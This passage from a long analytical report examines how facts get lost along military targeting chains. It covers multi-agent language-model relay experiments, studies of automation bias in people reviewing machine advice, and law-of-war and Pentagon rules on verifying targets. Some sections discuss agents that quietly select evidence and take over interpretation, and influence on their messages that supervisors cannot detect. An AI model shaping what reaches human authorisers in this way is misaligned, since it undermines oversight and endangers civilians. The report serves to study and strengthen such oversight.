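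Most of the information loss came from writing summaries of summaries. When one model wrote notes from the complete record, they contained 47% of a game's rules, compared with 24% when it worked from the previous note. Telling the models to record their evidence, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference. Stronger models had the same problem in harder games.

This could matter to an analyst watching the compound described at the beginning, which might be a depot or a bakery. Video from any one night shows trucks arriving. Only someone who compares several nights may notice that the trucks always leave for the town's shops before dawn. If each analyst works from the last summary and one night of video, that pattern may never appear in a note. Liu's remedy is to write each summary afresh from the full record, which requires the staff to keep the record and give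 the writer access to it. This problem would not have arisen with a plain label such as "school", which does not have to be inferred.

### Compared with people

Psychologists have studied human relays at least since Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932). In his experiments, people retold stories from memory along a chain, and the stories became shorter and more conventional. Mathematical models of such chains, which Liu discusses, predict a drift towards what each person already expects. The report of children at Uruzgan drifted in much the same way.

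Bartlett's retellings are not a fair baseline for Zeng's models, because Bartlett's participants worked from memory while the models had the previous message in front of them. A staff officer with the file open can copy it too. None of the experiments described here gave people and models the same briefs, instructions and time, as a fair comparison would. Still, a person could beat a model that keeps 97.3% of the facts, as in Zeng's result, by at most 2.7 percentage points, so for plain copying a strong model is about as good as a careful person or better.

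People may do better than language models at passing on what they have only partly understood. Liu based the games on a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games and each left a message for the next player. Liu reports that the human chains improved about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives, whereas every model chain fell behind a single agent. The comparison is rough because the games were different and each person had two lives instead of one.

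A telephone game among language models provides little evidence about how a human staff would perform, even when the models imitate people. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 studies that used language models to imitate human groups and found that 91.1% broke at least one of six rules of sound design. It also repeated some of these experiments under stricter conditions, and effects such as the decay of messages in a telephone game often vanished or reversed.

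### A wrong message against correct evidence

In the experiments described so far, the receiver went wrong because the message lacked information. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied receivers that already had the information they needed. One model drafted an answer to a question, and a second model received the draft along with its own evidence, such as text passages or a database's structure. The researchers compared the second model's answers with and without the draft, testing five receiver models on five sets of questions.

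The receiving models answered 2,667 questions correctly without the draft. With it, they got 297 of those wrong (11.1%), and the rate reached 32% for the worst combination of model and question set. The overall rate includes questions on which the draft was right, so the rate for wrong drafts alone must be higher. In 77 of 82 cases the researchers checked in detail, the receiving model had adopted the draft's exact wrong answer. The Kunduz gunship crew similarly trusted a radioed description over correct coordinates.

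Simple precautions did not help much. Labelling the draft as unverified tool output made no detectable difference, and neither did telling the receiver to prioritise its own evidence. Receivers that answered before seeing the draft still changed correct answers to wrong ones afterwards. Pointing to the exact error worked best, but someone has to know where the error is first.

Withholding all the drafts would also cause errors, because the drafts helped when the receiver would otherwise have been wrong. On questions with a correct draft, removing it lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points. Gong and colleagues calculate that a filter for bad messages would have to be right about 66% of the time on one set of questions, and 94% on another, to do more good than harm.

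Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, report a more encouraging result. They asked chains of three models whether voters should recall 32 Taiwanese politicians from office. Every model had the same official evidence, but the first also saw ten slanted comments from social media. The comments moved its judgement by 0.171 on a scale from −1 to +1. By the third model, the shift had shrunk by more than half, to 0.078, because the later models partly returned to their own reading of the evidence. Zeng's relays had no evidence of their own, which explains why his wrong name did not fade in the same way.

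The recovery was incomplete, though, and the detailed results are closer to what Gong and colleagues found than the averages suggest. In 366 handovers, a model inherited a judgement that differed from the one it reached alone, and in 58% of these it left the inherited judgement unchanged.

The influence was also hard to detect, because only 4.9% of the first model's written reasons repeated a claim from the comments. A supervisor who searched the messages for false claims would have found almost nothing. Yet most of the influence came through those written reasons. When the first model passed on only its score and confidence, the later models' average drift from their own judgements fell from 0.097 to 0.021.

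### Scores, facts and questions

Sending only a score can protect a receiver from some bias, but it can also discard the evidence the receiver needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one the shop delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent will correctly put the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. The agents can't learn whether the delivery matched the order by exchanging these probabilities, but they can by exchanging the connector types.

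In the notation used earlier, let X be whether the connectors match, Y everything the two agents know, and Z the pair of probabilities they report. The loss from reporting is

I(X;Y) − I(X;Z)

Here the agents' knowledge removes all the uncertainty, so I(X;Y) is 1 bit. Their reports remove none, so the whole bit is lost even though both agents are honest and make no calculation errors. Across nine variants of a related task, one model's measured penalty almost exactly matched the loss this kind of calculation predicted.

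Chu and Shen also tested the models on 60 orders with several specifications each. Combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers. When the agents forwarded the specifications instead, a model that read them got all 60 right. Similarly, comparing the two sets of coordinates would have exposed the mistake at Kunduz, but exchanging confidence levels could not have.

A complete message can also fail if the receiver does not use it properly. In another task, one agent held a table of 1,024 entries, and a second knew which entry mattered. When the first agent sent the whole table, the model that had to answer was right in 22 of 25 cases. When the second agent asked for the entry first, the model was right in all 25, although the message was much shorter. It was also right in all 25 with the whole table once the researchers gave it eight times as much room to reason, so the three earlier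 errors came from how it read the table, not from lost information.

Overlooking information and losing it along the chain need different repairs. More time or a better model may help a receiver that overlooks a caveat on page 40, but neither will help if an earlier relay replaced that page with a percentage. Chu and Shen suggest another option, letting the receiver ask questions. When the message had to be short, asking first gave 100 correct answers out of 100 on smaller tables, compared with 74 when the other agent had to guess what to send. A compact code that fitted the whole table into the message did just as well, so asking matters most when the full record is too long to send.

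### Who decides what reaches the authoriser

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that language-model agents should not combine battlefield data, such as video, intercepted messages and written reports, in lethal operations, even if a person makes the final decision. For example, a commander might tell an agent that a hostage is in one of several trucks and ask it to find out which. The agent would break the task into steps, direct sensors, decide which of two conflicting reports to believe, and judge when it had enough evidence to go back to the commander.

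Davidovic argues that such an agent takes over initiative, because it decides what to look for and when to involve a person, and interpretation, because it decides what the data and even its own instructions mean. Its memory of earlier missions can also change how much confidence it requires. Her test for human control is modest. Human judgement must be a substantial part of the explanation of why a particular target was struck. She concludes that the person who approves a strike fails this test if an agent chose the evidence that identified the target, because that evidence is what mostly explains the strike.

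She compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but an innocent man faces trial because the officer left out the video.

The relay experiments support part of Davidovic's argument, because they show that the person or model at the end of a chain depends heavily on what earlier stages selected. The reviewers in the service assignments improved nothing until they could read the sources. Davidovic also doubts that people could supervise such agents in real time without help from other agents, and the hidden influence of the Taiwanese comments gives some reason to share her doubt. But the results for Zeng's strong model suggest that relaying a message through an AI is not harmful in itself, so the argument applies much less to an agent that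 copies messages than to one that selects and interprets them.

The police officer in the analogy is human, so the argument also applies to human staff. People chose what the captain heard at Uruzgan, and people kept an outdated record of the school at Minab. If a decision based on someone else's selection of evidence lacks real judgement, many approvals lacked it long before language models. Davidovic could answer that some human judgement still explained those strikes, and that a court can question an officer who withheld an alibi. This is a good answer if human control is meant to hold somebody responsible, but if the aim is to protect civilians, the relevant comparison is how often the agent and the staff it replaces omit important facts, and nobody has published it.

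An authoriser can also keep some control over what they learn by querying the original records, as the agents in the lookup task did. This works only if the authoriser knows what to ask. The Israeli brigade that asked about guns on the World Central Kitchen convoy did not know to ask about the vehicles.

Agents may also leave out requests for information they need. In 32 of 50 exchanges in the lookup task, the messages from one small model, Gemma, never specified which entry it needed. Ao and colleagues propose that a system should refer a case to a person whenever the expected loss from deciding automatically exceeds the loss from a review. Suppose the loss from a wrongful strike is 200 times the loss from a review, and the review always finds the error. The system should then refer any target with more than a 0.5% chance of being civilian. For the unmarked targets in the invented chain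 of command at the start, the chance is 1.1%, so the system should refer them all. But a system that assumed warnings were always passed on would put the chance at 0.2% and, applying the rule correctly, refer none of them.

Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic, since the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 already calls for agents for tasks from campaign planning to the execution of strikes. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far this has progressed, and says there is no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system made by the American company Anduril, has a language model at its core. Among other safeguards, she recommends that some parts of an agent's control software should not depend on a language model's interpretation. For targeting, an ordinary program could attach the date of the last observation and the analysts' original notes to every proposal, regardless of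 the agent's assessment. The program would still need access to those notes, and that access was missing at Minab.

Armed forces could measure much of this on old cases. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which one model writes a neutral report, a second assesses only that report, and a third classifies the case from the assessment alone. The researchers save every version, so they can find the stage where a fact disappeared. An armed force could run the same chain on closed target files whose true contents it has since established, put an officer in the last position, and give half of the files to its human staff.

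## Experiments on people who identify targets with a machine's advice

Even when a fact has been lost along the chain of command, the person who authorises force can prevent a wrongful attack by noticing that the advice is wrong. Researchers usually test this by asking someone to identify what is in a picture, giving them advice that may be wrong, and letting them change their answer.

Automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, both depend on how reliable the machine is. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) defines automation bias as relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies. Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation from a machine that is right 99 times in 100 has therefore made a mistake but is not necessarily biased.

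Automation bias can lead a person to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale records risked errors of omission, but the experiments mostly measure errors of commission.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to take a survey, and 236 completed it. The cadets learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out at once whether each answer was right. They were then tested on ten pictures, five easier and five harder, with time limits of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden.

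After most answers, the cadet received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing and training. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The cadet then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In about one round in eight, the cadet received no advice and could not revise the answer.

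In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Kahn and colleagues used the 702 who had attended university and were 25 or younger as their comparison group. The table covers the easier pictures with AI advice, where participants could see enough to check the answer. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

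| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer, share of all these rounds | 3.9% (2.5% to 5.9%) | 9.0% (7.7% to 10.5%) |
| Changed to a wrong answer, share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% (4.4% to 12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) |
| Did not switch after right advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% (40.1% to 48.7%) | 45.1% (42.7% to 47.6%) |

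The rates for rounds with wrong advice are the most useful. They are the researchers' own estimates, adjusted for differences between the groups and for repeated answers by the same person. The other intervals treat every round as independent, so they are a little too narrow.

Kahn and colleagues call the last row algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. The figures do not appear to support this. The AI's advice was correct in about half of the rounds, so the 44.4% of all rounds classed as aversion is nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so a cadet whose first answer was correct and who kept it seems to have been counted as rejecting the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids this problem by counting only cases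 in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

Counting only disagreements would also raise the rate of harmful switching, because people who started with the wrong answer could not switch to it. If cadets got 77% of their first answers right, as they did in practice, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one about 11% of the time when the AI contradicted them.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. Describing the adviser as an AI or a human made little difference (6.5% and 6.1%). These rates come from the paper's text. Its tables give overall switching rates about twice as high for both cadets and the public, without an explanation, but cadets switch less than the public in both the text and the tables.

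Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Robots in the moral loop*, that human and robot advisers had similar influence. After three months of exercises with a robot or a human adviser, 62 American military cadets had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. About 49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human changed their choice after hearing the adviser's advice. The choice depended on values, though, so the cadets could not check the advice against a picture.

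### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, but they accept that their data can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft during practice. The matched public identified 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer.

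The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but those scores were based on only five pictures and so are a crude measure of skill. After the researchers accounted for group, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. This is some evidence against the idea that teaching cadets about AI caused the gap. The three years between the surveys may also have contributed to it.

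In the full nine-country survey, people's responses to an AI's advice did vary with their AI background, an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The chance of changing an answer after the advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better. Their more useful finding is that among people who had done poorly in practice, those with more background were better at telling which corrections to accept, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

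### Why an accurate machine's errors are hard to catch

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Complacency is one possible explanation, and simple probability is another.

Suppose a reviewer is right 77% of the time and makes errors independently of the machine. If the machine is right 75% of the time, the reviewer will be right in 53% of their disagreements. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the reviewer will be right in only 3% of them. More generally, let h be the reviewer's accuracy and m the machine's. With two possible answers, the reviewer is more likely to be right in a disagreement only if

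(1 − m)h > m(1 − h)

which simplifies to h > m. A less accurate reviewer who looks at the same evidence should therefore always defer, and will then catch none of the machine's errors. Overall there will still be fewer mistakes than with the worse machine. But the human approval adds no protection unless the reviewer knows something that the machine does not, or can tell which cases it finds hard.

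People also defer to a machine's advice when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

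### Less time and more decisions

Time pressure seems to make people rely on a machine more, but the evidence that it makes them accept more of its errors is weak. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants judged whether two faces matched, with help from a recognition system. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44.4% under high time pressure, 45.3% under medium and 31.1% under low. The difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each level of pressure.

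*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists who were given an AI's suggestions. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make their errors more severe. They were also reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often on the harder pictures, but in those pictures more of the aircraft was hidden and people also had less time.

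The 7 to 10 seconds in the aircraft task were shorter than the 20 seconds an Israeli officer reported spending on each name in Gaza. This comparison is of limited use because the survey's participants had something to examine, while the officer was mainly checking that the target was male.

None of these experiments tested how the number of decisions affects a reviewer. West Point cadets made ten decisions, and about half of the advice they saw was wrong. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer will often see a long run of good advice before an error. The radiologists' results suggest that such a run could affect reviewers greatly, but a proper test would compare short and long runs with the same errors.

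### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission. Software recommended a vehicle each time and was right 75% of the time. When the software also displayed the reasoning behind its recommendations, the students accepted 91% of correct ones, compared with about 86% without it. They rejected 73% of wrong ones, almost the same as the 72% without it.

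The software sometimes made errors because its calculation left out something on the map, such as rain on a vehicle's route. With the detailed explanation, the students could have noticed that the map's rain symbol was missing from the calculation, yet they caught no more of the software's errors than with the simpler display.

Half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. The students rejected wrong advice 74% of the time when the software was somewhat confident, but only 64% when it was highly confident. In 100 missions with 25 wrong recommendations, they would miss about 5 of the 20 errors labelled "somewhat" confident and 2 of the 5 labelled "highly" confident. The labels shifted attention towards the doubtful cases but did not reduce the total missed, which was also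 about 7 for students who saw no labels.

A smaller study, *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, had better results with an image classifier that prompted people for help when its confidence was low. Participants relied on it more appropriately and trusted it about 34% more, but each round had only eight participants. Such displays can show only uncertainty that the software detects, so software that treats an outdated record as current will report high confidence in the wrong answer.

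Explanations can also mislead. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations changed how much participants relied on an AI's predictions but not participants' overall accuracy. Participants were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* argues that explanations can steer people towards evidence that fits the machine's answer, especially when time is short.

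It also cites evidence that forming a judgement before seeing the advice can reduce overreliance. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested several versions of this idea with an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, people could choose when to ask for advice, and did so in 27% of rounds. This made them no more accurate overall than always seeing it. They followed advice more often when they had asked for it, but when they did not ask, they made more mistakes on pairs of faces that the AI had judged correctly.

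### When the evidence is out of sight

In most of these experiments, participants could look at the picture again after reading the advice. A person authorising a strike often has only a summary, and so may have nothing to compare the advice with and no independent first judgement to defend.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) came closer to this situation. Participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each marked as enemy or civilian for 0.65 seconds. One picture then reappeared without its mark. Participants had to recall the mark, hear a robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot told them it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

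When the robot disagreed, 135 people in a laboratory reversed their answers 58.3% of the time, and 423 people online did so 67.3% of the time. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. People who kept their answers had been more confident in them from the start.

These reversal rates are several times the 11% estimated for the cadets, which fits the idea that people defer more when they cannot check the advice. But the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and advisers, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from the missing picture. Participants had also once seen the mark that identified the target, so they had a memory to consult, which an officer would lack if the file never mentioned a school.

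The West Point data may contain a better comparison. In the harder rounds, one identifying feature was completely hidden, so cadets could not verify the advice by looking. Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out of their error analysis, which makes sense for measuring automation bias but excludes the rounds most like a real approval. Publishing the results of these rounds separately would show how the same cadets behaved when they could check the advice and when they could not.

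They would still show only part of the answer, because the cadets had to choose friend or enemy, while an authoriser can also say that the evidence is insufficient. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost eliminated this response, even though the advice was usually wrong. Participants also gave more wrong answers and felt more confident. Rewarding accuracy helped, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without the AI. If officers behave the same way, a recommendation could stop them from noticing that the file doesn't support a decision.

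### What a test of missing information would vary

In a suitable experiment, researchers would give officers target files with one-page summaries. In a few files, the summary would describe a building as a depot, but an analyst's original note would describe it as a bakery. The researchers would vary what happens to that note.

| What the officer receives | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| A summary that includes the note | Whether officers act on a fact they have |
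| A summary without the note, and access to the original file | Whether they look for a fact without a prompt |
| The same, with the date of the last observation | Whether a sign of age makes them look |
| A summary without the note, and no access to the file | Whether they recognise how little they know |

Officers would need to be able to approve, refuse or ask for more information, and asking should take time, because otherwise they could open every file. The researchers should also compare summaries by people with summaries by a language model, and vary the time limit, the number of files and whether a recommendation appears. More information may not be enough by itself. *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, found that in a task with uninhabited vehicles, extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

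Without the file, no officer can pick out the bakery, because its summary looks like any other. The researchers could instead ask officers to estimate the probability that an approved target is civilian. An officer who assumes that summaries keep every warning will underestimate this probability, as the commander does in the invented chain of command.

Such a study would not have to be very large. Suppose 2% of the files conceal a bakery, and the researchers want an 80% chance of distinguishing a group that catches half of the bakeries from one that catches 70%. Each group would have to judge about 93 concealed bakeries. That would take about 4,650 files, or 47 officers reading 100 each. The number needed would be somewhat higher because answers from the same officer tend to be similar. Since an officer who approves nothing would catch every bakery, the researchers would also have to count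 how many genuine depots each group refused.

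## What the law and military policy require of an authoriser who was not told

An officer who approves a strike based on a wrong summary has not necessarily broken the law. The law of war requires attackers to check their targets, but it judges their decisions by the information reasonably available at the time. That standard is hard to apply when another office of the same armed force had the information that would have stopped the attack.

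### The duty to verify a target

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 obliges anyone who plans an attack, or decides to launch one, to take every feasible step to check that the target is military. Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The duty to verify therefore applies to the authoriser as well as the staff who prepared the file, though the authoriser need not make every check in person.

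What counts as feasible depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites a later treaty on mines and booby traps, which defines feasible as whatever is practically possible given both humanitarian and military considerations. A headquarters with several days and a list of fixed buildings has to do more than a Patriot crew with one minute.

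Under Article 50, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that a school, a house or another normally civilian building is not in military use if its use is in doubt.

These presumptions help only if the authoriser has some doubt, and the target record for Minab apparently showed none.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain and Australia, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. The customary duty also applies in conflicts that are not between states, such as the later war in Afghanistan. The presumption of civilian status has been more contested. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual rejected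 it as a legal rule until 2023, when the Pentagon revised the manual to direct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

### What counts as available information

The standard for judging commanders is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated through northern Norway in 1944. He ordered his troops to destroy houses and other property across the province of Finnmark because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. They did not pursue him on the scale he feared. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on the charge concerning this destruction but convicted him on others. It held that he could honestly have concluded, from the situation as it appeared to him, that the destruction was necessary.

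A standard that required only honesty would excuse a careless commander, so later versions also require commanders to be reasonable. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders must decide on "information from all sources which is reasonably available to them". In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

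None of these texts settles whether a fact held elsewhere in the same force counts as available to the commander. The most workable reading is that it does if a reasonable inquiry would have found it, which fits the words "from all sources" and "reasonably". If only facts that had reached the commander counted, a force could protect its commanders from blame by keeping its databases apart, while counting everything recorded anywhere in the force would make an officer answerable for a note in a tool they had never heard of.

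On that reading, the altitude of Flight 655 was available, because it was on a readout in front of the captain's adviser. The Kunduz hospital's coordinates were also available, through a radio call to headquarters. It is less clear whether the 2019 note about Minab was available, because nobody has said publicly whether a vetting request would have led someone to search the tool that held it. But the school's website and its entry on Google Maps were clearly available, so the case against the planners does not depend on the note.

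Senior commanders may also have a duty to make sure that information reaches them. In 2000 a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Serbia wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. A commander who runs a poor system would have less excuse for not being told. Yet the committee opposed prosecuting anyone for the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, on the grounds that another agency had given the senior leaders wrong information. Just Security notes that American planners reportedly relied on an outdated map. Lawyers on either side of the Minab case could cite the committee's report.

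### Was the Minab strike unlawful?

Just Security identifies two possible breaches. The missiles hit a civilian building, which on its face violates the rule against attacking civilian objects. Planners also appear to have used years-old records of a fixed site, even though satellite images showed it was in civilian use. This would breach Article 57 even if everyone involved believed the records.

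Under the more lenient American reading of the first rule, an attack is lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was military. The two possible breaches then largely overlap, because it is hard to call a belief reasonable if the planners skipped checks they could have made.

The best defence of the strike is that the officers at CENTCOM had reason to trust the record. A specialist agency maintained it, staff had revalidated it more than once, and a force planning 1,000 strikes cannot repeat every agency's work. This defence is fairly strong for the officer who approved the list, but much weaker for the United States as a whole, which also ran the agency, kept the databases separate and cut the staff who might have looked up the building.

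Lack of time is also a weak excuse. Human Rights Watch argues that a party to a conflict should not be able to create its own time pressure and then cite it to excuse missed precautions. This argument depends on how "feasible" is read and is not settled law. The definition allows for military considerations such as surprise, and a government may have good reasons to attack within days. But the building had stood in the same place for years, and CENTCOM's target list was reportedly decades old, so much of the checking could have happened before there was a deadline.

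Whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles also matters, and Just Security treats it as a separate question under the duty of constant care. If the later missiles hit minutes after the first, as the account of the principal's telephone calls implies, commanders may have had a chance to learn that children were inside. If all the missiles were already in flight when the first one hit, that chance was probably very small.

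### A state's breach and a person's crime

A state is responsible for what all members of its armed forces do. This rule appears in Article 91 of the protocol and in the Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has joined. A state can therefore break the law and owe compensation because of the combined failures of many people, even if none of them committed a crime.

A criminal court must find a particular person guilty. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects, and it generally requires both intent and knowledge. Just Security concludes that an error from an old database falls well short of this standard. The UN investigators who found reasonable grounds in September to consider the strike a war crime evidently disagree. Their conclusion is easier to reach if recklessness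 is enough, as the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Galić case. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined the Rome Statute, so the ICC would not normally have jurisdiction.

Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates, but it is hard to apply to an authoriser who was not told. Just Security describes the test as actual knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information, but the Rome Statute applies the conscious disregard test only to civilian superiors. Under Article 28, a military commander is liable if they knew or should have known of the crimes. This difference matters little at Minab, because the article also requires that a subordinate committed a crime. If nobody in the chain meant to hit a school, there may be no such crime.

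A prosecutor cannot prove what an authoriser knew by combining the knowledge of different people. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, an American appeals court allowed a jury to combine what the bank's employees knew, but the defendant was the bank itself. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, and each must have the required state of mind.

According to Just Security, dereliction of duty under American military law is the more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that a person had a duty, knew of it or should have known, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but would not have to prove an intent to hit a school. Even so, there would be a difficulty in the case against each possible defendant over Minab.

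| Person | What they apparently knew | What would be hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst who wrote the 2019 note | The site had changed | A duty to correct the official database as well |
| Staff who revalidated the record | The record, and perhaps some images | That they knew they needed current evidence |
| Officers who produced the coordinates | The agency's classification | That trusting it was negligent |
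| The officer who approved the target | A listed military site | That anything gave them a reason to ask |

The charge also applies only to uniformed personnel, and many intelligence analysts are civilians. Military law generally allows five years to bring charges, so a failure in 2019 may be too old to charge, though failures in later revalidations may not be. The staff who revalidated the record seem the most exposed to the charge, since checking it was their task.

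The government has to investigate even if prosecution is unlikely. According to Just Security, a credible allegation of a serious violation triggers this duty, which the Pentagon's rules restate. An investigation is the only way to find out who knew what, so withholding the report on Minab makes it harder to hold individuals responsible.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on human control, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against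 sudden or massed attacks. A system like Patriot appears to be exempt.

Most of the directive's requirements about information concern the machine. Its interface must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show the system's status and how to switch functions on and off. An interface that worked as intended might have helped the Patriot director who did not realise that his launchers would fire by themselves. But an interface could meet all these requirements and still show a school as a naval facility.

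Two of the directive's provisions are more relevant to lost facts. The first requires data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", which could support a right to see the evidence behind a target. The second requires people who authorise the use of these weapons to act with "appropriate care". An officer who never asks how old a record is may fail that test, but the directive does not specify what such care involves.

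Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for repeating the phrase about human judgment without clarifying it. American diplomats had defended the vagueness in a 2018 paper to the UN talks, arguing that the right level of judgment varies between weapons and situations. It does vary, since a crew defending a ship cannot study a file as a planner can. But the Pentagon could still require specific information for each kind of situation, such as the date of the last observation for any planned strike on a building.

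The larger gap is that the directive covers only weapon systems. Maven does not fire anything, so it seems to fall outside the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that connects sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. This could bring such software under the directive's testing rules, but an authoriser could still receive a record that does not show how old it is.

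On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. In late July, Tan (2026) discussed the update as still to come in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest one available.

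The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI and respect for the chain of command, but does not mention what an authoriser should know about a target. It also rescinds a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration "and associated guidance". That guidance had barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning to the reader. This was one of the few official rules about what the next person in the chain must be told. The White House ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex, either of which might restore the rule.

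Other policies are weaker or secret. A 2021 memo sets out the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which cover more than weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes the director of a congressional audit as saying that the memo is not a binding instruction. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so the answers may improve.

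The Pentagon has also replaced the 2018 targeting doctrine, under which vetting was optional. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished edition, approved in April 2026, that anticipates AI starting actions while humans monitor them. The new edition adds material on reducing civilian harm, but the public cannot see whether vetting is still optional. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and a human was presumably also in the loop when the Minab approval was given.

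### Meaningful human control and the UN talks

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. The group later explained that such control requires, among other things, that the user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context of use. By this definition, an officer who receives a false description of a building lacks meaningful control, however long they have to decide.

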